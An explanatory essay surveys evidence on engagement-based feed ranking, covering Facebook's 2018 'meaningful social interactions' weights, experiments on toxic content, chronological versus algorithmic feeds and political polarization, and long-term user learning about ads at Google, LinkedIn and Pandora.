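The best-documented case of a company choosing such weights is Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed, which began as an attempt to make users better off. That January, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing of professional video, which research had linked to lower well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to reconstruct what followed. The documents also show that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that the change was partly motivated by staff's fear that people would eventually stop using the service.

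Facebook called the new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it in points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30, with multipliers for how close the two people were. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives a range of 15 to 30 points for comments, depending on length. Staff developed the first version in just over a month at the end of 2017, according to internal notes that CNN obtained. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the change was not a "sea change", since the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had drawn on a lot of research and tested several versions.

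An invented example shows what such weights can do when a feed uses them to rank posts. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a calm post and a 0.2% chance of commenting on it. For a quarrelsome post the chances are 4% and 1%. With 1 point for a like and 30 for a comment, the scores are

calm post: 1 × 0.10 + 30 × 0.002 = 0.16

quarrelsome post: 1 × 0.04 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.34

The quarrelsome post scores much higher, although the user is more than twice as likely to like the calm one. The calm post would rank first if a comment earned less than 7.5 points. High weights on comments also help the posts that Facebook wanted to promote. For example, a friend's birth announcement with a 20% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment would score 0.80, more than either post. But the formula gives congratulations and insults the same 30 points.

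The change succeeded by its own measure. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would, but the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 found that the change had mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in repeated surveys by data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Internal researchers reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new weights favoured. Facebook had replaced one engagement metric with another that it believed was closer to well-being, but the surveys suggested that the new metric still did not track well-being closely enough.

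Public debate has focused on the angry-face emoji. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, revealed that from 2017 Facebook's ranking had treated an emoji reaction as worth five likes. The Cato Institute objected that all the emoji had this weight, and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the rule must have promoted far more affection than anger. This fairly corrects the idea that Facebook singled out anger, but it doesn't show that the weight was harmless, because 100 angry reactions still raised a post's ranking as much as 500 likes.

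Staff proposed several changes, including reducing the part of the formula that ranked a post higher if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Early tests suggested that doing this for political and health posts would reduce the spread of false content, and Facebook did so in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other posts. Zuckerberg was open to a test but, Stepanov wrote to colleagues, would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced the MSI metric for the sake of users' well-being, but now used it as a guardrail, which obstructed a change meant to protect them.

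Facebook later reduced the weight it gave to some kinds of engagement. By September 2020 emoji reactions were worth between 0 and 2 points, and "angry" was eventually worth none. In August 2021 the company said it was extending tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of the ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits. He also argued that people will find some way to exploit any optimisation, and said Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some had been growing since long before Facebook existed.

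Stone's point limits what the documents can prove. They contain no public comparison of how hostile people's feeds were under the old and new rankings, and outside data do not provide one either. About 14 months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns were doing well on Facebook and that angry reactions dominated many pages, but Nieman Lab noted that this content might have risen without the change.

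### What authors learn to write

The Facebook documents include complaints from people who write posts for a living. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, told the company that its ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled. BuzzFeed had its own reasons to complain, since its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018.

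Political parties had less to gain from what they admitted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the change to the algorithm. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that although they tried to avoid them, "you use what works". The researchers heard similar accounts in Taiwan and India. These are recollections and estimates, and a party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own tone. Still, parties in several countries described the same response, which is what one would expect from people who track their engagement.

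An ordinary A/B test misses this response because the effect reaches both groups, which is also why such tests tend to miss harm to other people. A party has no reason to write differently for a ranking that only 1% of users see, and once everyone sees it, the party's angrier posts appear in every feed. By August 2018, when the tests found more daily users under MSI, people writing posts had had seven months to adjust, so the comparison would have missed any harm from their new habits.

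Upworthy, a site known for viral stories, ran its own A/B tests, showing visitors different headlines for the same story at random and keeping the one that got the most clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 22,743 of these tests in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. The tests covered about 105,000 versions of stories, which were shown about 370 million times and clicked 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it. The effect is small in absolute terms, since the average click rate was roughly 1.54% and one more negative word would raise it to about 1.58%. But an editor who always keeps the headline with the most clicks will drift towards negative ones, even without intending to.

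The Upworthy tests are unusually clean evidence because they showed randomly assigned readers different headlines for the same story. The result came from readers' clicks and an editor's rule for picking the winner, without any ranking by a social network. The tests are weaker evidence that engagement favours divisive content. Words associated with sadness raised clicks, while words associated with anger had no clear effect, and a headline about a dying child is negative without being divisive. Clicks also don't show whether readers were glad to have read the story.

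### What users do when the hostility goes

If hostile posts keep people on a service, hiding those posts should reduce use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested this without the platforms' help in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. In 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension that promised in general terms to improve their experience of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of observation, the extension hid toxic text from about half of them, chosen at random, for six weeks. It hid any post or comment that a classifier scored above 0.3, which means roughly that three people in ten would call it toxic. The next post moved up to fill the space, usually within half a second, and the platforms' algorithms could not detect that anything had been hidden.

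The extension hid 7% of what people would have seen, and the average toxicity of what remained was 73% lower than in the control group's feeds. An index of engagement across the three sites fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The effects were largest on Facebook, where people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (a 9.2% drop) and saw 27% fewer ads. On Twitter they saw 6% fewer ads. People also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on a set of 38 other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

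A company that judged this change by an ordinary engagement metric would reject it even if it left users better off. If the company did make the change, part of the lost time would go to its competitors. The extension worked only on desktop browsers, but participants also posted less from Twitter's mobile app, so they do not seem to have moved their arguments to their phones.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people to find out whether toxic posts made users better or worse off. Those who were shown more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although doing so took time and earned them nothing. The researchers then asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in a later task. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a comparable neutral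 one, which suggests that the hateful post made them worse off. They wanted no extra money to read a post that was merely profane, and they found it more entertaining than a clean version.

Toxic posts make people curious, and whether people regret reading them depends on the post. This fits the model of the two selves, in which content that leaves people wanting more can also be enjoyable. A toxicity classifier is therefore a rough guide to harm, since it groups swearing with hatred. The welfare evidence is also fairly weak, because it comes from people who were paid to read a few posts, and the result for hateful posts is only suggestive.

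In the browser experiment, people who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it. The average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension did not alter what they wrote. This may be partly because people can't reply in kind to insults they never see. They may also learn from the feed what behaviour is normal. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* supports this explanation with four experiments on 7,295 people. Engagement-based ranking led participants to overestimate how common moralised political posts were, and this was associated with stronger intentions to write such posts. On Bluesky, however, eight weeks of engagement-based ranking did not significantly change how people posted, liked or shared. Intentions in a simulated network may not predict behaviour on a real one, or the Bluesky feeds may have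 differed too little to change anyone's habits.

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied what happens when a platform switches ranking off, rather than only hiding toxic posts. The platform, TipTop (a pseudonym), is an Indian app similar to TikTok with about 200 million users. From February 2023, it gave 2 million randomly chosen users a feed of random posts in their language, while 6 million others kept the usual feed, which the company had built to maximise time spent. Kalra analysed about 232,000 active users who read Hindi, focusing on toxic posts, many of which attacked India's Muslim minority.

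Users with the random feed saw about 14 toxic posts in the first month, 27% fewer than the 19 that others saw. They also spent 35% less time on the app. Much of that drop has nothing to do with hate, since most people on TipTop want greetings and devotional posts, which a random feed also makes harder to find. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* quotes a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee reported that use "immediately drops" wherever the company turns ranking off, and that people prefer ranked feeds to chronological ones. The same employee thought that ranking had made friendships shallower, because it lets people have friends they don't care about without seeing their posts.

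The averages hide opposite effects on different users. Kalra divided people into five groups by how much toxic content they had seen before the experiment. Those in the top group normally saw 38 toxic posts a month, and the random feed cut this by 49%. Those in the bottom group normally saw 10, and the random feed showed them 3 more, so personalised ranking had been reducing their exposure. The claim that the algorithm spreads hate is therefore true only for some TipTop users, depending largely on what they had engaged with before.

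Users with the random feed shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than in the number they saw, because they became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they came across one. This increase was largest among people who had previously seen the most toxic content. Users with the random feed also searched more, but posts found by searching made up only about 0.01% of views, far too few to explain the result. Users who had previously seen little toxic content did not share more of it when the random feed showed them more. Kalra concludes that behaviour follows existing tastes, and estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic content reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%.

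The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the browser experiment, in which people's own posts became much less toxic. Most TipTop users never write posts and only share other people's. It is also easier to stop swearing at strangers who aren't swearing at you than to lose interest in a subject. And TipTop's users had spent months or years training the algorithm on their preferences, so it may have partly shaped some of the tastes that Kalra treats as fixed. An experiment that starts with established users can't determine whether it did.

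The users with the strongest preference for toxic posts cut their use of the app the most, viewing 23% fewer posts of all kinds. In *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, a 2026 talk, Kalra attributes most of the fall in toxic exposure to this reduced use. In a follow-up survey, these users reported spending more time on other platforms, where Kalra could not observe what they read.

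## Whether those feeds change attitudes, and what other rankings cost

Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about each political side right after reading a tweet. Any added dislike of the other side may fade by the next morning. To find out whether ranked feeds have lasting effects, researchers have to change people's feeds for weeks and then ask about politics in a separate survey. Most of these studies measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

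### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The best-known experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with help from Meta, which owns both. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the academics proposed the questions and designs, Meta could reject them only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote.

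*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, some had a reverse-chronological feed while the rest kept the usual ranking. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge.

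In a second experiment, Guess's team removed every reshared post from some people's Facebook feeds for three months. Facebook's own researchers had found misinformation and toxicity unusually common among reshares. Political news in these people's feeds fell by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. They also clicked and reacted less. Polarization again did not change, but they ended up knowing less about the news. Guess's explanation is that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

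Attitudes also showed no measurable change in two related experiments. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced by about a third the content that 23,377 people saw from sources that shared their politics. These people saw less uncivil language and more content from sources with opposing politics, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports that a cut of about 70% in content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation had no measurable effect, even on people who had previously seen a lot of it.

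Four different changes to the feed produced no detectable change in polarization. This is good evidence that a few months of Facebook's ranking, rather than an alternative, does not make a large difference to how an ordinary user feels about the other party.

### Why a chronological feed is a poor baseline

Bagchi and colleagues, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking during the study, to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud after the election. The experiment ran from October to December, so for part of that time the comparison group's feed had less misinformation than usual. This would make the ordinary algorithm look better at keeping out misinformation than it was.

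The objection applies less to the finding on polarization, because the two groups' feeds still differed a great deal. But the experiment partly tested an emergency ranking that Facebook did not keep, and outside researchers can't hold a company's ranking fixed while they study it.

The comparison would have been hard to interpret in a normal year too. Meta's ranking predicts engagement, but it also demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* points out. A chronological feed removes both, so the rise in untrustworthy content may come from losing the demotion, in which case it is weak evidence about the effects of optimising for engagement.

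A chronological feed also favours whoever posts most. If a user has 20 friends who each post once a day and belongs to one group with 200 posts a day, the group fills 91% of the feed. Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, argue that the results depend on which posts are eligible, and that a chronological feed of only friends' original posts would probably perform very differently. Iyer spent more than four years at Meta working on the social effects of its ranking. A better test of optimising for engagement would keep the eligible posts and the penalties the same and change only the weights on likes, comments and shares.

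Iyer and Schroeder also doubt that surveys of settled attitudes can detect much in three months. Most people have firm views on anything they consider important, and the experiments changed one source of information while leaving television, friends and politicians as they were. An internal Facebook study with a larger sample had found no effect of big ranking changes on general measures of meaningfulness and well-being, and its researchers recommended asking people about specific experiences instead. This warning is reasonable, but if no feasible survey could ever detect an effect on attitudes, no experiment could count against the claim that there is one. Later experiments did find effects, so detecting them is possible.

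### Switching the algorithm on

In 2023 X let its users choose between a ranked feed, called "For you", and a chronological one, called "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without X's involvement. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final sample was 4,965 people.

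Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and switching it off for people who had.

Switching it on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD. It also moved people's views on policy and current events to the right, by 0.12 SD on an index of all such questions. They gave higher priority to issues such as immigration, crime and inflation, objected more to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and took a more pro-Russian view of the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these views. The raw percentages show the difference:

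| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

On the political questions, people who stayed on the chronological feed differed from the other three groups, which looked much alike. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, newcomers gave roughly the same answers as its regular users, but regular users who spent seven weeks off it did not come to answer like the people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

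Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization, party loyalty or wellbeing. People can apparently change their minds about a war or a court case without changing how they feel about Democrats and Republicans. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are too rigid to change in so short a time.

### Why switching it off did so little

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher in the ranked feed. The feeds differed most in the types of account behind the political content. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the ranked feed and 26.7% of the chronological one, while posts from political activists made up 27.3% and 21.5%.

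People who switched the algorithm on began following some of the accounts it showed them, especially conservative activists, but did not follow a larger number of liberal accounts. Accounts that someone follows also appear in their chronological feed. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and the ranked feed leads them to add five activists who each post 20 times a day. If they go back to the chronological feed, half of its posts will come from those five activists. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that people in their experiment who had switched the algorithm on would have found 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched.

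This would also explain the result at Meta, where Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of turning the algorithm off. Their participants left the ranked feed but kept the friends, pages and groups they had picked up over years of ranking. Leaving a platform altogether removes those too, and Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier experiment in which people deactivated Facebook did reduce political polarization.

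The asymmetry might also arise because different kinds of people were using each feed before the experiment. X shows the ranked feed by default, so people on the chronological one had deliberately chosen it, and they were older, whiter and more educated than the rest. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but people who want more control over what they read might react more strongly when they lose it. About three times as many people took part in the switching-off comparison as in the switching-on one, so a shortage of data does not explain the asymmetry.

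It is harder to say what the experiment implies about optimising for engagement. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes, so engagement clearly mattered to the ranking. But the researchers compared X's whole algorithm with none, and they note that its effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. The rightward tilt may come from engagement, from some other choice by the company, or from both. (An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so he can't be the whole explanation.)

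The more general worry is that a default setting changed people's opinions without their asking for it, and that switching the setting off did not undo the change. The move to the right is not in itself a harm, and a move to the left would not be either. An A/B test on engagement would have shown only that people used X more.

### Rankings designed to reduce hostility

Switching between two existing feeds changes many things at once, so other researchers have left the platform's ranking in place and altered only the part they suspected of affecting attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that moving these posts down for ten days reduced affective polarization by 2.1 points on a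 100-point scale.

Stray and colleagues then tested five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three of the five through a competition among researchers. Their browser extension took roughly the first 50 posts a platform was about to show, sent the text to their server, and displayed the rearranged list. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group whose posts passed through the same server unchanged, so everyone had the same short delay.

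Two of the rankings favoured "bridging" posts, meaning posts with qualities that may help people get on across political lines. One of these also penalised hostile posts, using the score

score = B − ½P − ½T

where B is a post's average rating for six good qualities (such as reasoning, compassion and curiosity), P is its rating for divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T is its rating for toxicity, including insults and threats. Language models supplied the ratings. Unlike the formulas that platforms use, this one contains no prediction of what the user will click. But the platform had already used its own ranking to choose the 50 posts, so engagement still decided which posts were in the running.

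The other three rankings brought in new posts. One added news from 95 reliable outlets with varied politics. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The last replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes about the parties, such as a post in which a prominent conservative supports a Democratic politician.

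Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. On a scale from 0 to 100, people felt on average about 40 points warmer towards their own side than towards the other, and the new rankings narrowed this gap by about 1.5 points, or less than 4%. That change alone narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the combined index meets it. Stray and colleagues compare the reduction to undoing two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization. People also became slightly more trusting of others in general, but their wellbeing, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change significantly.

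The results differed from one ranking to another. An asterisk marks effects that are significant at the 5% level:

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Time on the three sites (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging posts up, hostile posts down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.06 |
| Bridging posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.26 |
| News added | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.03 |
| Posts that challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.06 |
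| Posts that both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.30* |

The differences in polarization are too small to say which ranking works best. Participants also answered questions about their experience over the previous two weeks, such as whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly. Their reported experience got worse by 0.038 SD overall, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenge stereotypes. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a Prosocial Ranking Challenge post on the results, Stray suggests this may be because the team had no chance to test the rankings on users and improve them, or because news about the other side is "just kind of a downer". The added posts also came from accounts that people had not chosen to follow.

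In the Bluesky experiment described in the previous section, William Brady's team also tested a "diversified" feed alongside the engagement-based and chronological ones. The diversified feed ranked very prolific accounts lower and made toxic posts less likely to appear. According to Kellogg Insight, it only reduced the influence of users whom engagement-based ranking amplifies, and did not select for a range of political views.

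Northwestern University reports that people with the diversified feed saw less toxic and outraged content than people with the engagement-based one, and enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. They also judged more accurately how inappropriate other users found toxic posts, which people with the engagement-based feed underestimated. The engagement-based group also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. This leaves users with false beliefs about the people around them, a more direct harm than most of those in the polarization research. The effect of a chronological feed depends on the ranking it replaces. On Bluesky, it contained less political content than the engagement-based feed, while on Meta's platforms it contained more than the usual ranking.

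### Why the experiments disagree

Some experiments changed people's attitudes and others did not, and their length doesn't explain the difference. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in ten days, while Guess and colleagues found none in three months. What the researchers changed in the feed seems to matter more. A chronological feed on Facebook reduced incivility but added political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have opposite effects on how people feel about the other side. Piccardi's extension moved only posts that the researchers had reason to think were harmful. Even so, Nyhan and colleagues reduced uncivil language and found no effect on attitudes, so reducing hostile content doesn't always change them.

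The results also depend on which attitudes researchers measure. Views on a recent event, such as a new criminal investigation, are easier to change than feelings about a party that someone has supported for decades. If researchers had measured only affective polarization on X, they would have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect.

The findings may also disagree less than they seem to, because "no significant effect" is compatible with a small one. When people on X switched the algorithm on, the index of partisanship and affective polarization changed by −0.004 SD (p = 0.82), which implies a margin of error of roughly 0.035 SD either way. An effect as small as the 0.027 SD that Stray and colleagues found would fit within that margin, so the two studies may have measured similar effects, with only Stray and colleagues having enough precision to distinguish theirs from zero.

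Like ordinary A/B tests, these experiments can't measure how politicians and publishers would change their writing to suit a different ranking. Milli and colleagues, Iyer and Schroeder, and Stray all consider this limit important. Stray expects his team's rankings to have larger effects if a platform adopted them, because less polarized people share less polarizing material, authors would adapt, and his extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

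That is plausible, but authors can also adapt in unhelpful ways. A ranking that rewards personal stories and signs of compassion gives people a reason to invent stories and fake compassion. Facebook meant its 2018 formula to reward conversations between friends, but it ended up rewarding arguments. The experiment ran for six months on the feeds of a few thousand users, which gave nobody a reason to game the new scores, so it may overstate how well they would work in wide use.

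### What less hostile feeds cost

The chronological feeds at Meta look like a poor trade, because they greatly reduced use and produced no measurable improvement in people's attitudes. But a chronological feed also removes what ranking does well, so these results don't show that every improvement to a feed must greatly reduce use. The experiment that hid toxic posts is better evidence that improving a feed can reduce use, since it left most of each feed in place and people still spent less time on Facebook.

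Stray and colleagues found a smaller overall drop in use, of 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, which is only weakly significant. Their rankings reduced use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Stray concludes that at least one platform could do more for society without losing engagement.

The increase on X is the main evidence for this, but there is some reason to doubt it. Participants spent only about three minutes a day there on their computers, so 0.32 minutes is a rise of more than 10%. Companies rarely get a rise that large from a ranking designed to increase use, let alone from one that ignores it, so under Twyman's law the result should be checked for a mistake. The pooled figures for time are also almost identical to those for the two bridging rankings alone. A simple average of the five rankings gives an increase on X of only about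 0.13 minutes, because the posts meant to appeal to both parties reduced use there by half a minute. Time on X varied greatly between people, so a few heavy users could have moved these averages.

Even if the increase is real, it doesn't prove that X could reduce polarization while increasing use. Each participant had the same kind of ranking on all three platforms, so the survey can't show which platform made them less hostile. The drop in hostility might have come from Facebook, where use fell.

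A 2% loss could cancel out a year of a team's work, so a company would see it as more serious than a researcher would. On Facebook alone, the loss was nearly 7%, enough for a company that judges rankings by time spent to reject the new one.

But these were first attempts by outsiders. A platform could try hundreds of versions and keep those that reduce hostility with the least loss of use, just as the engineers in *PASTO* found settings that raised watch time without losing likes or shares. The ranking that moved bridging posts up and hostile ones down is an encouraging start. It reduced polarization, did not significantly worsen people's experience, and left their total time on the three sites almost unchanged. Users may object to some alternatives more than the company does. Adding news reduced polarization by about as much and hardly affected total time, but people reported worse experiences.

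To run such a search, a company would have to measure attitudes as well as clicks. A single survey needs roughly 21,500 completed responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 SD. Surveying the same people before and after, as Stray and colleagues did, reduces that number. Few academic teams can recruit on this scale, and Stray's had to approach more than 250,000 people to get its sample. For a platform with hundreds of millions of users, the survey would be modest in size but far too slow to run for every release.

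## Costs that appear after the test ends: advertising, notifications and trust

When researchers hid toxic posts on Facebook, people used the site less within weeks, so an ordinary test would have shown the company this loss. More ads and notifications, by contrast, tend to raise revenue or visits straight away, but over the following months people may learn to ignore them, come back less often or leave. A company that tests for two weeks therefore measures the gain but misses much of the later harm to users and to itself.

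### What a two-week test misses

User learning is a lasting change in behaviour that comes from experience with a product. It can make a short test overstate or understate the long-term effect. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes novelty effects, where people try something because it is new and then lose interest, and primacy effects, where they use it more as they get used to it.

People learn slowly partly because they don't use most products often. Someone who opens an app once a week sees a new version only twice in a two-week test. Small changes also take time to notice. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, treat ads as the price of a free music service, and point out that people notice a higher monetary price more easily than a few extra ads. Listening to music is also a habit, and habits change gradually.

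A formula from Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, helps to show which effects arrive late. Slightly simplified, it is

revenue = sessions × ads per session × clicks per ad × price per click

If LinkedIn puts more ads in its feed, ads per session rise on the first day. Later, members may visit less, stop looking at the ads, or click so rarely that advertisers lose interest. A short test mostly captures the first-day effect.

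Suppose a change to the ads raises revenue by 2.0% in a two-week test, but users eventually learn to click 2.6% less often. Long-run revenue would then fall by about 0.65% (1.020 × 0.974 ≈ 0.9935). Any learned fall in clicking of more than about 1.96% would turn the gain into a loss. A company that trusted the two-week result would release the change, lose money, and leave its users with ads they find less worth looking at.

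### How Google measured ad blindness

Running the test for longer does not solve the problem by itself. After three months, the difference between the groups combines two things: how people react to the ads in front of them today, and what they have learned from the ads they saw before. The first is usually much larger, and it shifts with the seasons and with every other change to the product. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, report that at Google they found it "basically impossible" to correct for these shifts with statistics, so they changed the design of the experiment instead. It has three stages:

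1. Both groups get the same product, to check that they behave alike to begin with.
2. For about three months, one group gets the new version and the other keeps the old one.
3. Both groups get the same product again, and the analysts measure any difference that remains.

In the third stage, the two groups see the same kind of ads under the same conditions, so any difference between them must come from what they experienced in the second stage. If the control group clicks on 10% of ads and the group that previously had more ads clicks on 9.74%, the earlier exposure to more ads has reduced clicking by 2.6%.

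The drawback is that this method measures learning only at the end of the test. To track learning as it happens, Hohnhold and colleagues added a third group, drawn afresh every day from a large pool of people who normally got the old version. These people saw the new version for that day only. They had the same ads as the long-term treatment group but had not had months to get used to them, so the difference between the two groups measured learning up to that point.

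The team applied this to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads on Google's search page. People in some groups became less inclined to click on ads, which the team calls ads blindness, and people in others became more inclined, which it calls sightedness. In each group, this inclination approached a new level along an exponential curve, changing quickly at first and then more slowly. All ten curves had about the same learning rate.

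A hypothetical example shows how such a curve affects the result of a short test. Suppose that, as people learn, half of the eventual 2.6% fall in clicking happens in the first six weeks, half of the rest in the next six, and so on. On day 14 they click only about 0.5% less, so the change still appears to raise revenue by about 1.5%. The change doesn't start to lose money until week 12.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang's *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) found that people learned to click on ads more or less often depending on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked on, apparently because they judged new ads by recent ones. Quality meant how relevant an ad was and how good the page it led to was. Because quality can be measured in days, the team could build a model that predicted long-term effects from short-term data, and Google used it to choose between versions of its ad system.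 The model was based on few observations because each required a study of about three months, and the team found the effects of changes to page design much harder to predict than those of changes to the ads.

In response to these results, Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear in 2011, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The paper, as quoted in Gwern's *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, estimates that users would respond well enough for long-term revenue to rise, but gives no figure. Gwern notes that it also doesn't report the effect of the number of ads on how many people kept using Google.

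Google's decision to show fewer mobile ads is good evidence that testing for a commercial metric need not harm users. The company kept its commercial aim but measured it over a longer period. However, it measured clicks, and a learned fall in clicks mainly hurts Google, while users who learn to skip bad ads are partly protected from them. If people had kept clicking at the same rate however bad the ads were, Google would have found no ad blindness and had less reason to show fewer ads. A long test therefore protects users from an annoyance only if they respond to it in a way that hurts the company.

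Long tests can also mislead, as *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) warns, drawing on experience at Microsoft. Many services recognise a visitor by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. People who delete their cookies or change devices may come back in the other group. Users who can still be followed after six months are therefore unusual. If a change also drives people away, those who remain are the ones who minded it least. This survivorship bias matters for several of the experiments below.

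### Twenty-one months of ads on Pandora

Goli and colleagues studied the number of ads on Pandora, an American internet radio service that interrupts its free music with audio ads. From June 2014 to April 2016, the company assigned nine groups, each with 1% of its listeners, to different ad schedules in its mobile apps. The schedules combined three, four or six breaks an hour with one ad per break, two ads per break, or alternating breaks of one and two ads. A control group of another 10% kept the usual schedule of four breaks an hour, alternating between one and two ads. The analysis covers almost 35 million people.

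Pandora didn't always have an ad to fill each slot, so the groups differed less than planned. The lightest schedule played 2.7 ads an hour and the heaviest played 5.0. In the final month, people on the heaviest schedule listened for 4.5% fewer hours than people on the lightest. Listening fell roughly linearly, by about 2.1% for each additional ad per hour. For a given number of ads, people slightly preferred shorter, more frequent breaks.

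The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. In the first month or so, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%. By the end of the experiment, it reduced listening by 0.07%. A one-month test would therefore have underestimated listeners' sensitivity to ads by a factor of about three. In a later experiment on more than seven million Pandora users, reported in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, listening again took over a year to settle.

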